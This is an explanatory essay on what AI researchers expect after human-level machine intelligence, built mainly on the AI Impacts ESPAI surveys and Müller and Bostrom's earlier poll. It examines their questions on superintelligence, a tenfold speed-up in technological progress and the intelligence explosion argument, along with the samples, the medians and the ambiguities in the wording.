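# What AI researchers expect after human-level machine intelligence: survey answers on superintelligence, explosive progress and the intelligence explosion

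## The questions, the people asked and the ideas behind them

The main question in surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers is usually when machines will be able to do everything that people can do. Fewer questions are about what would happen after that, such as how soon machines would be vastly better than people, whether technology as a whole would start to improve much faster, and whether AI that works on AI would set off a runaway process. The answers to these questions need not follow from the date. For example, a researcher can expect human-level machines in ten years and slow change afterwards. Most of the evidence on these later questions comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

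"Takeoff" is the term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Writers on the subject mostly argue about its speed. A takeoff of a few months would leave governments and companies almost no time to react, while one that took decades would more closely resemble past technological changes.

The classic argument for expecting a takeoff comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could presumably design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He added, in a line that Gizmodo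 quotes, that people would never need to invent anything else. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (dated 1966 in some bibliographies), begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good's argument includes no timetable, whereas the survey questions specify time periods. The timing matters because if each generation of machines took twenty years to design the next, the machines would keep improving but nobody would call it an explosion.

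### What counts as human-level

The AI Impacts surveys ask what will happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 editions by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI can therefore exist while most offices still employ people. The definition is strict, however, and excludes a machine that outperforms every surgeon but costs more than one, as well as a machine that can do nearly every task but not all of them.

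In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues deliberately tightened the definition from an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that machines could do most professions at the level of a typical human. They did so partly because they feared that people had read the older definition as a fairly low level of performance, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The follow-up questions therefore measure time from a late starting point, because by the time machines can do the very last task better and more cheaply than people, they will probably be far ahead at a great many others.

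AI Impacts asked other respondents about a similar milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every existing job "better and more cheaply" than the humans who now hold it. Like HLMI, FAOL concerns feasibility, not adoption. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave FAOL an even chance was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time.

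Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the FAOL question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking through particular jobs may make full automation look harder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, also suggests that some people may have read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite the wording.

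The gap matters because the questions about superintelligence and faster technological progress are both about what happens after HLMI. If a change of wording can shift forecasts of human-level AI by more than half a century, two people answering a question about "two years after HLMI" may have different moments in mind.

### How to read the answers

A forecast of this kind is conditional. It gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Suppose a newspaper asks eight engineers, "Assume that the city will build the new bridge at some point. How likely is it that traffic in the old town will halve within two years of the opening?" They answer 0, 10, 10, 30, 30, 60, 60 and 95 percent.

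Respondents are asked to assume that human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when they forecast what would follow it. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever be built can therefore still think explosive progress would probably follow it. A delay in HLMI's arrival is not, in itself, a reason to change that answer, so expected dates for HLMI can move a long way while forecasts about its aftermath stay the same, without any contradiction.

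The median, here 30 percent, is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It does not mean that 30 percent of the engineers expect traffic to halve. The interquartile range, here 10 to 60 percent, covers the middle half of the answers. It measures how much the engineers disagree with one another, not how unsure any one of them is.

AI Impacts reports plain medians for the probabilities that people give for the period after HLMI. It handles dates in a more elaborate way. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10 percent chance within 15 years, 50 percent within 40 and 90 percent within 100. The analysts fit a smooth curve from the gamma family to those three points, which gives a cumulative probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) for respondent *i* at every future time *t*. Then they average the curves of all *n* respondents:

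*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The published year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI is the year in which this average curve reaches 50 percent. It can differ from the median of respondents' individual 50 percent years, because respondents who expect HLMI very early or very late shift the average curve.

### Who took the survey

AI Impacts writes to people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research rather than choosing experts by reputation, so it is fairly clear whom the sample is supposed to represent. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, responded.

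The 2022 edition went to a random half of authors from the same two conferences, because the team shared the email addresses it had collected with a different survey. It drew 738 respondents, 17 percent of those contacted. For 2023 the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. They found addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people reached, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent.

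Surveying researchers from more venues could distort comparisons between years if those from the new venues hold different opinions. But Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58 percent of the total, held views very similar to those of the full sample.

The low response rate is a more obvious worry, since people with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to respond. To reduce this bias, the organisers described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They also offered 50 dollars, after a pilot in which paid invitations drew substantially more responses than unpaid ones. They later looked up details of people who had not responded and found that women had taken part at about 66 percent of the base rate and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84 percent.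 People with Asian undergraduate degrees expect HLMI earlier than others do, so a sample representative in that respect would lean towards earlier dates.

Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the survey either, since only about one respondent in ten reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that people who had given the matter little or no thought had the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad as respondents overall. This suggests that enthusiasts did not skew that estimate, but it is only indirect evidence about the questions on what follows HLMI, where a person's interest in the subject could matter more or less.

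The sample included few enthusiasts, so most respondents were giving quick opinions on a subject they had not studied closely. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) opens with a form that gives an estimated completion time of around 15 minutes and calls for "current best guesses". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. This limitation matters more for some questions than for others. A machine-learning researcher knows a good deal about what makes AI systems improve, but is closer to an educated outsider on how fast the world's technology improves, which also depends on factories, laboratories, regulators and money.

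### Three questions about what comes next

Three questions in the ESPAI are about what happens after human-level AI, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives their full wording. For the superintelligence question, respondents estimate the chance that, within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, there will be machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions (vastly more capable or vastly cheaper). For the question on explosive technological progress, they estimate the chance that, within the same two periods, machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. For the intelligence explosion question, they read a short version of the argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and so speed up further progress, and rate on a five-step scale how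 likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

Only the questions on superintelligence and explosive progress begin with an explicit instruction to assume that HLMI will exist. The argument in the intelligence explosion question depends instead on AI systems doing nearly all research and development, which could in principle happen before machines are better and cheaper than humans at every task.

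To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents. The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists how many people answered each of the three:

| Number of people who answered | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence after HLMI | 214 | 371 | 282 |
| Explosive technological progress after HLMI | 225 | 339 | 298 |
| Intelligence explosion argument | 232 | 386 | 299 |
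| Any question in the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |

The 2023 survey had almost four times as many participants as the 2022 survey, but each of these three questions drew fewer answers. Each participant in this block received only one of the three, so the roughly 880 answers came from about 880 different people, a little under a third of everyone who took part. Citing the 2023 figures on superintelligence as the view of thousands of researchers therefore overstates the sample by a factor of ten.

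Three hundred randomly chosen people are still enough for a decent estimate of a median. If all 2,778 respondents had answered, their median would lie, with about 95% confidence, between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the answers received. Random selection doesn't correct any bias caused by people who never replied to the invitation.

The separate groups also make it impossible to check whether people's answers in 2023 were consistent. Someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up within two years of HLMI is very likely should presumably also find the intelligence explosion argument fairly convincing, but nobody answered both questions. The earlier editions had some overlap. In 2016, 352 people gave about 670 answers to the three questions, and AI Impacts calculated correlations among those who had received two of them. In 2022, 738 people gave about 1,100 answers, so some of them must also have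 answered more than one question.

Fixing the periods at two and thirty years may also affect the answers. When AI Impacts asks about the date of HLMI, it gives half of the respondents a set of years and asks for probabilities, and gives the other half a set of probabilities and asks for years. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away, although the two forms should logically produce the same answer.

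The ESPAI asks about superintelligence and explosive progress only by giving a number of years and asking for a probability, which is the form that produced the later dates. If the same pattern holds here, respondents might name a surprisingly short time if asked how many years after HLMI there would be an even chance of superintelligence.

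## How soon machines would be vastly better than humans

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier poll that asked about the same periods as AI Impacts, two years and thirty years after human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31 percent.

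The questionnaire went to four groups with quite different views of the field. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and they were often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. The second had come to Oxford in December 2012 for two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), where participants typically think AI research should aim directly at general abilities instead of narrow technical problems. The third was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The fourth was the hundred most cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and mostly did technical work. Of those who replied, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline and 20 gave philosophy.

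This poll used the older, looser definition of HLMI, which only required machines to match typical humans in most professions. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. They then chose the probability, in whole percentages, that within two years and within thirty years of their arrival there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

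| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies and did much to raise the overall thirty-year median to 75 percent. No other group had a median above 60 percent. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but this is too strong a description of the most cited authors, at least half of whom put the chance of that at 50 percent or lower. Somewhat fewer than 170 people replied, because anyone who belonged to two groups answered once and was counted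 in both.

Müller and Bostrom give averages only for all respondents together. The average probability was 19 percent within two years and 62 percent within thirty. The two-year average is nearly double the median, so a minority must have given much higher probabilities than the rest. The thirty-year average is below the median because some people gave very low probabilities.

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 24 percentage points on the two-year question and 35 on the thirty-year question. Answers spread evenly between 0 and 100 would have given about 29 points (100 divided by the square root of 12). The thirty-year answers varied more than that, so many of them must have been near one end of the scale or the other.

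People who reject the subject may have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are far too few to tell. The check also covered only the date of HLMI, and someone like Dreyfus might differ most on what comes afterwards.

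### The question in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked a similar question since 2016. It asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then to estimate how likely it is that there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Respondents give one percentage for within two years of HLMI and another for within thirty years.

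The 2022 form, which AI Impacts published as respondents saw it, defines HLMI above the question. It does not specify how much better or cheaper counts as "vastly."

In 2023 the median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. The two-year median was also 10 percent in 2016, and Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 1 to 25 percent for that year. So about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 percent or lower, and about a quarter put it at 25 percent or higher. A government might reasonably leave the possibility out of its plans if it thought the chance was 1 percent, but not if it thought the chance was 25 percent.

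In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues describe the question as being about "all tasks", and a caption in the preprint on the 2023 survey does the same, but respondents read "all professions". The difference could matter because the forecasts for tasks and for occupations were far apart.

### Two starting points and two finishing lines

The two polls use the same abbreviation, HLMI, for different things, and they also differ in what machines must achieve afterwards.

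| | Müller and Bostrom | ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work at the start | Most professions | Every task |
| Standard at the start | At least as good as a typical human | Better than human workers |
| Cost at the start | Not mentioned | Cheaper than human workers |
| Range of work at the finish | Most professions | All professions |
| Standard at the finish | Greatly surpasses every human | Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper |
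| Median, within 2 years | 10% | 10% (2023) |
| Median, within 30 years | 75% | 60% (2023) |

Let *a*ₚ(*t*) be how many times better machines are than people at profession *p* in year *t*, so that 1 means they are equal, and let *V* be whatever multiple counts as "vastly" better. If we treat tasks and professions as interchangeable, HLMI in the ESPAI sense arrives when the smallest *a*ₚ(*t*), which belongs to the profession where machines do worst relative to people, rises above 1. Machines are vastly better at all professions when the smallest *a*ₚ(*t*) reaches *V*.

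Suppose wiring houses is the last thing machines learn to do better and more cheaply than people. By then they may have been far better than every human chemist for ten years. But the ESPAI question is whether they will also be far better than every electrician within the next two years. If robots improve slowly, the answer could well be no, however fast machines improve at chemistry.

In Müller and Bostrom's poll, machines start by matching a typical human and must then greatly surpass the best people in most professions. In the ESPAI, machines are already better than human workers at every task at the start, and becoming vastly cheaper is enough to meet the later standard. Both differences should make the ESPAI probabilities higher, but the ESPAI also covers all professions rather than most, which should make them lower.

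The results do not obviously fit this, since the overall medians are the same at two years and the ESPAI median is lower at thirty. The mix of respondents probably explains more of the gap than the wording does. People who publish at machine-learning conferences presumably have more in common with the Greek researchers and the most cited authors than with people who attend an AGI conference. The Greek researchers gave medians of 5 percent for two years and 55 percent for thirty, and the most cited authors gave 5 and 50 percent. The ESPAI medians of 10 and 60 percent are slightly higher, as one would expect if the head start and the cheaper alternative made a difference.

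I would not put much weight on that comparison, however.

The step from 5 to 10 percent rests on at most 55 people and may be noise. With only 29 answers, even in a random sample, the true median could lie anywhere between about the 32nd and the 68th percentile of the answers received. The polls were also taken years apart.

### What would count as vastly better

A system that did every job as well as a good human worker, but twice as fast, would be a noticeable improvement, though few people would call it "vastly" better. It would barely exceed the ESPAI's starting point, because HLMI there must already be better and cheaper than human workers. The older poll starts with machines that match a typical human, so the system would be further past that starting point, but it would still not greatly surpass the best people in each profession.

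The reading matters because a doubling might require little more than cheaper hardware. In a 2016 question about the causes of AI progress, AI Impacts told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. If that rate continued, the computing behind a given machine would become 20^(*t*/10) times cheaper after *t* years, or about 1.8 times cheaper after two. Its owners could then run it nearly twice as fast, or run nearly twice as many copies, for the same money.

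Anyone who expected this trend to last and thought a doubling was enough should have given a high probability that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them. Yet about three-quarters of the 2016 respondents said 25 percent or less. Most of them presumably thought a doubling was not enough, expected hardware to improve more slowly, or were thinking about jobs in which computing is not the main cost.

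A system only marginally more capable than human workers would meet the later milestone if it cost a hundredth as much, because the definition includes the words "or vastly cheaper". HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than humans, whereas the later milestone requires only one of these advantages to become vast. This differs from the usual meaning of superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom quote Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which a cheap machine of roughly human ability does not meet. Such a machine could still change the world a great deal, because a laboratory could hire a hundred such researchers for the price of one person.

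Because of the "or", a consistent researcher's answer must be at least as high as her probability for either outcome alone. If she took the whole bracket into account and answered 10 percent, her probability for vastly more capable machines cannot be above 10 percent. For consistent respondents, the medians of 10 and 60 percent are therefore upper limits on the median probability of machines vastly more capable than humans at all professions.

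Respondents may not have paid much attention to the bracketed wording, under which vastly cheaper machines also count. At the rate of hardware progress given in the 2016 questionnaire, computing becomes 100 times cheaper in about 15 years and 8,000 times cheaper in 30. For work whose cost is mostly computing, machines that start out cheaper than people would therefore be vastly cheaper well within 30 years. The median of 60 percent looks low by comparison. Researchers may also have expected hardware progress to slow down, or thought of jobs such as plumbing and nursing, where machines would need bodies as well as chips. The published medians are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

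A machine far beyond every human scientist would still fail the ESPAI test if it were only slightly better than a good nurse and not much cheaper, because the test covers every profession. Some work may not leave room for a vast improvement in quality. If a good nurse already draws blood without trouble nearly every time, even a perfect machine would not be vastly more capable at it, and could meet the condition only by being much cheaper.

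A researcher could therefore answer 5 percent for two years while thinking it very likely that machines would outclass all human scientists by then. This makes the answers harder to use for judging Good's argument about machines that design better machines. That argument depends on skill at research and engineering, and a machine could be very good at both but mediocre at nursing.

The older poll allows more unevenness in a machine's abilities, but how much more depends on whether "most" refers to the professions on a list or to the jobs that most people do. Actuaries and cashiers each appear once on a list of professions, although many more people work as cashiers. A machine that is far ahead of everyone at desk work but no better than people at physical work might therefore be far ahead in most of the listed professions without being far ahead in the jobs that most people do. Müller and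 Bostrom acknowledge that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify which they meant in their definition of HLMI, and the same ambiguity affects their question about what follows it.

### How much the vagueness matters

A critic could conclude that the two-year figure is close to meaningless, because respondents who expect the same future could give very different answers depending on what they take "vastly" to mean. Suppose they all see a 60 percent chance that machines will be at least twice as good as humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, a 20 percent chance that they will be ten times as good, and a 1 percent chance that they will be a hundred times as good. Respondents who take "vastly" to mean double will answer 60, those who take it to mean tenfold will answer 20, and those who take it to mean a hundredfold will answer 1.

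The range of 1 to 25 percent could be partly due to respondents interpreting the questions differently. AI Impacts included an optional box on the 2022 form for respondents to explain their interpretations, but taking the median of the percentages cannot correct for these differences.

AI Impacts used the same wording in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a change in the question cannot explain any change in the median between those years. This supports comparisons over time but does little to support the figure itself, because the wording could bias the answers by the same unknown amount in each survey.

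Comparing the surveys also requires assuming that researchers understood "vastly better" in the same way each time. A respondent who had used ChatGPT for most of a year before the 2023 survey may have expected more from a vastly better machine than a respondent in 2016 did. If so, the median could have stayed the same even though researchers' expectations had changed.

The critic goes too far, though, because each respondent presumably had the same idea of "vastly better" in mind when giving a probability for two years and another for thirty. The difference between the medians, 10 and 60 percent, therefore does not depend on everyone sharing a definition. At least half of the respondents thought machines that were vastly better by their own definition were unlikely within two years of HLMI, and at least half thought them more likely than not within thirty.

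Loose readings of "vastly" also raise the answers, yet the two-year answers were still low. A stricter definition, such as a hundredfold advantage in capability at every profession, would presumably have lowered them further. The main reason for caution is that the fixed periods in the question may have lowered the answers.

The 10 percent figure is reasonable evidence that most of these researchers did not expect machines to become vastly better than people at every profession within two years, but much weaker evidence that they saw a one-in-ten chance of any particular event. AI Impacts could have narrowed the range of readings by suggesting how many times better "vastly better" meant, as it suggests a multiple in its question about explosive technological progress.

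## Whether technological progress would speed up tenfold

AI Impacts included a question about explosive technological progress in its 2022 survey. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will eventually exist and estimate the chance that machine intelligence will "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" the "rate of global technological improvement". They gave one percentage for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty. The 2023 survey used the same wording.

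In 2023 the median estimates of the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically after human-level machine intelligence were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. The two-year median was also 20 percent in 2016. Grace and colleagues found an interquartile range of 5 to 50 percent that year, so about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50 percent or more and about a quarter put it at 5 percent or less.

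The researchers who wrote up the results introduced the word "explosive". Respondents read only "dramatically increase", with a tenfold increase as an example. Someone who considers a fivefold rise dramatic could reasonably give a higher answer than if the question had specified a tenfold rise.

HLMI is defined by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, but the tenfold speed-up counts only if it happens. A respondent who thinks machines could make technology improve ten times faster may still answer 5 percent because she expects governments or companies to hold them back. Respondents also did not have to assume that science would continue without major disruption, as they did for the date of HLMI, so they could allow for wars and bans.

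### What a tenfold rate means

The level of technology is what people know how to make and do, and its rate of improvement is how fast that level rises. If a new battery halves the cost of storing electricity, and batteries then improve as slowly as before, the level has jumped but the lasting rate of improvement hasn't changed.

HLMI would itself be an enormous jump in technology. A respondent who counted that jump as part of the first two years' progress could give a high answer without expecting later inventions to come faster.

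At ten times the earlier rate, the world would make a decade's worth of progress every year. According to the 2016 questionnaire, computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over ten years, a price drop of about 26 percent a year. At ten times that pace, a calculation that costs 1,000 dollars today would cost 50 dollars in a year and 2.50 dollars in two. After thirty years it would be about 10³⁹ times cheaper, which is hardly believable. A tenfold rate probably could not last that long in every field, but the question only requires the rate to reach that level at some point within the period.

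How much progress the world would have made by then depends on the path. Let *r*(*t*) be the pace of progress *t* years after HLMI, as a multiple of the earlier pace. If it climbs by a constant percentage each year and reaches ten after *T* years, then *r*(*t*) = 10^(*t*/*T*), and the total progress, counted in years at the old pace, is

*P*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ 10^(*t*/*T*) d*t* = 9*T* / ln 10 ≈ 3.9*T*

The same answer of 80 percent is consistent with several different futures. With *T* = 2, the pace doubles about every seven months, and two years bring nearly 8 years' worth of progress. With *T* = 30, the pace doubles every nine years, and thirty years bring about 117 years' worth. If the pace instead jumped tenfold at once and stayed there, the total over thirty years would be 300 years' worth, or about 30 if the jump came only at the very end.

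AI Impacts also doesn't specify which earlier pace to compare with. If progress is three times as fast as today when HLMI arrives and later reaches twelve times today's pace, it will have sped up twelvefold from today but only fourfold from HLMI's arrival.

The 2023 answers give some reason to expect a head start of this kind. According to Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 19 years a machine could carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years. But when respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last for machines to take over, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the natural and social sciences (77). If scientists are among the last to be replaced, most of the speed-up would have to come after HLMI.

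### What would count as evidence

Economists often measure technological progress by productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year, a tenfold speedup would raise that to about 10 percent, enough to double output from the same resources in a little over seven years instead of seventy. But inventions only raise productivity once people use them.

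One could instead measure progress by the time from discovery to product. Suppose that drug companies discover 12 useful drugs a year and each takes ten years to reach pharmacies. If machines raised discoveries to 120 a year but testing and approval took as long as before, pharmacies would still receive 12 new drugs a year for the next ten years, and the time from discovery to product would stay at ten years. If companies instead cut the delay to five years without discovering more drugs, a burst of new drugs would reach pharmacies, and then the number would fall back to 12 a year.

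Cost curves, which track the falling price of one technology, would probably show a change soonest. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues point out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular, so a sharp break should be easy to see. But each curve covers only one technology. If computing improved ten times as fast while everything else improved at its old pace, and computing counted for a tenth of the total, technology as a whole would improve only 1.9 times as fast. A cost curve can also mislead because replacing expensive workers with cheap machines would lower prices once, even if nobody invented anything afterwards.

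These measures could therefore give different results for years. Computing prices might indicate a tenfold speed-up while productivity figures had barely moved. AI Impacts asks about "global" improvement, which suggests a broad average, but does not specify how much weight each technology should have.

### More machines or better machines

Even without superintelligence, a very large number of machines, each about as good as a competent human researcher, might be enough to speed up progress. The number needed depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress.

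AI Impacts has asked survey respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much researcher effort. The form gives 50 and 20 percent as example answers. If the rate of progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers, an answer of 50 percent means that λ = 1, so ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. An answer of 20 percent means that halving *N* leaves 80 percent of the progress, so λ is about 0.32 and a tenfold speedup would take about 1,300 times as many researchers.

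Suppose that at HLMI a research budget can buy just enough machines to match the existing human workforce. If the budget stays fixed and computing keeps getting 20 times cheaper every decade, the number of machine researchers would grow tenfold in about 8 years and 1,300-fold in about 24. Both times are well outside the two-year period but within the thirty-year one. An equivalent increase within two years would require spending far more on machines or making each of them much more productive.

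The numbers 50 and 20 are examples from the survey form, not findings. The answers from 2023 do suggest that AI researchers did not see their own labour as the main constraint. Grace and colleagues found that respondents thought AI progress would slow most if the cost of computing fell less, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms were halved, though they thought all of these mattered substantially. The evidence is fairly weak, because so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood. It also concerns only AI, where experiments mostly need computers, while research in chemistry and medicine has other needs.

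Superintelligence might also not speed up technological progress tenfold. Even if machines were vastly better than people at every profession, governments could keep them out of laboratories, or their owners could use them mainly for work other than research, such as advertising.

### Faster invention without faster growth

In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues list the effect of HLMI on economic growth among the questions that motivate the survey. The survey has no question about growth, and its question about technological improvement is a poor substitute, because technology, in the sense of what people know how to make, can improve without raising economic output. A laboratory could design a hundred better solar panels in a year, but if nobody built factories to make them, the economy would produce no more electricity.

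Conversely, output might rise very fast with almost no new inventions. If machines can do every job, an economy can grow simply by building more of them and setting them to work with existing designs.

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it takes less than ten. For comparison, he notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs.

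Alexander's estimate is about how quickly AI spreads, but it bears on the survey question because AI cannot speed up research until laboratories use it. If laboratories adopted AI as slowly as offices, a tenfold speed-up within two years would be unlikely. But his estimate starts from a milestone that is easier to reach than HLMI, which also covers physical work, so much of the adoption could happen before HLMI arrives. Laboratories may also adopt AI faster than offices do.

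### How long the physical world would take

The case for a fast speed-up is that machine researchers would be cheaper to add than human ones. A human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a machine scientist can be copied as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Good's argument that human invention would end relies on machines designing better machines, but even without that, cheap copies would give the world far more researchers than it has now.

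The usual reply is that researchers also need resources. Writing about AI research in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says nobody knows how progress behaves when there is far more talent than computing power. He thinks AI's self-improvement could stall completely for lack of computing power, or could accelerate rapidly. Other fields might be short of laboratory space, telescopes or patients for clinical trials.

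Suppose a share *s* of the time a project takes goes on waiting for physical processes, and machines do the rest *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

The speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. If a ten-year drug project includes three years of waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, infinitely fast thinking would still leave those three years, so the project would go about 3.3 times faster. Faster thinking alone can make a project ten times faster only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the original time.

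People who expect a fast speed-up can answer that projects need not run one after another. Running ten times as many drug trials at once would eventually produce about ten times as many results, even if each trial took as long as before. Machines might also choose better experiments and so need fewer. More trials would require more buildings and equipment, but HLMI could do every task, including building and running laboratories.

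That answer is correct but incomplete, because the robots that would build the laboratories must themselves be manufactured, and the factories for them may not exist when HLMI arrives. If research needs ten times as much physical capacity to go ten times as fast, that capacity must double about every seven months to get there in two years, which is very fast for factories and power stations. To get there in thirty years, it must double only about every nine years, which is ordinary for a growing industry. A researcher who reasoned this way would give a low probability for two years and a high one for thirty, as the median respondents did, though it is not possible to tell from the published figures how many of them had such delays in mind.

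Regulation could add years. Astral Codex Ten lists it among the obstacles to adoption, and Alexander expects adoption to be slow if AI is not clever enough to get past them. He also considers the possibility that AI quickly becomes superhumanly good at organising its own spread. He notes that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer did in nearly every way, including the growth of company revenue. This is some evidence that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies, although selling subscriptions to office workers is much easier than winning approval for a new drug or reactor.

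A government that wanted faster progress could shorten an approval process, and companies could move some of their work to a country with looser rules. But a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years would still take five years, however many machines were available, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted survival.

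## The intelligence explosion argument and how researchers rated it

The remaining question in this part of the survey asks for an opinion of an argument, where the other two ask for forecasts. AI Impacts presents the argument as something that "some people have argued". It is a modern version of Good's reasoning, with a condition at the start and a time limit at the end:

1. Suppose that AI systems "do nearly all research and development".
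2. Improvements in AI will then speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI.
3. In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", meaning more than ten times faster.

Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". They do not write down a percentage, but pick one of five answers, each with its own range of probabilities. In 2023, 299 people answered:

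| Answer | Range of probabilities | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 9% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 20% |
| About even chance | 41–60% | 24% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even chance", as in 2016 and 2022, but only narrowly, because the two lowest answers together drew 47 percent. If the respondents who chose "about even chance" had probabilities spread evenly from 41 to 60 percent, the median would be about 43 percent. It would be 50 percent if they all took "about even" literally.

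Four of the five answers drew between 20 and 24 percent each, close to what random choice would produce. The exception was "quite likely": fewer than half as many researchers thought the argument quite likely to be correct as thought it quite unlikely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes researchers as still divided.

Grace and colleagues conclude from all three questions together that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility "substantial credence". That is a fair summary, but it rests more on the low two-year forecasts than on this question, where the median answer was close to even odds.

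### What the wording leaves open

The argument is only that the loop could cause a tenfold speed-up. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of one has to agree, and might rate the argument 95 percent likely to be correct. If everyone had read "could" this literally, high ratings should have been common. They were rare, so most respondents either took "could" to mean something like "probably would" or doubted that such a speed-up was possible at all.

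The phrase "broadly correct" leaves respondents more room for interpretation. Suppose a researcher accepts the argument's reasoning but disagrees with both of its numbers, expecting the loop to make progress six times faster over eight years. She might choose "likely" because the argument is roughly right, or "unlikely" because it is wrong about the speed.

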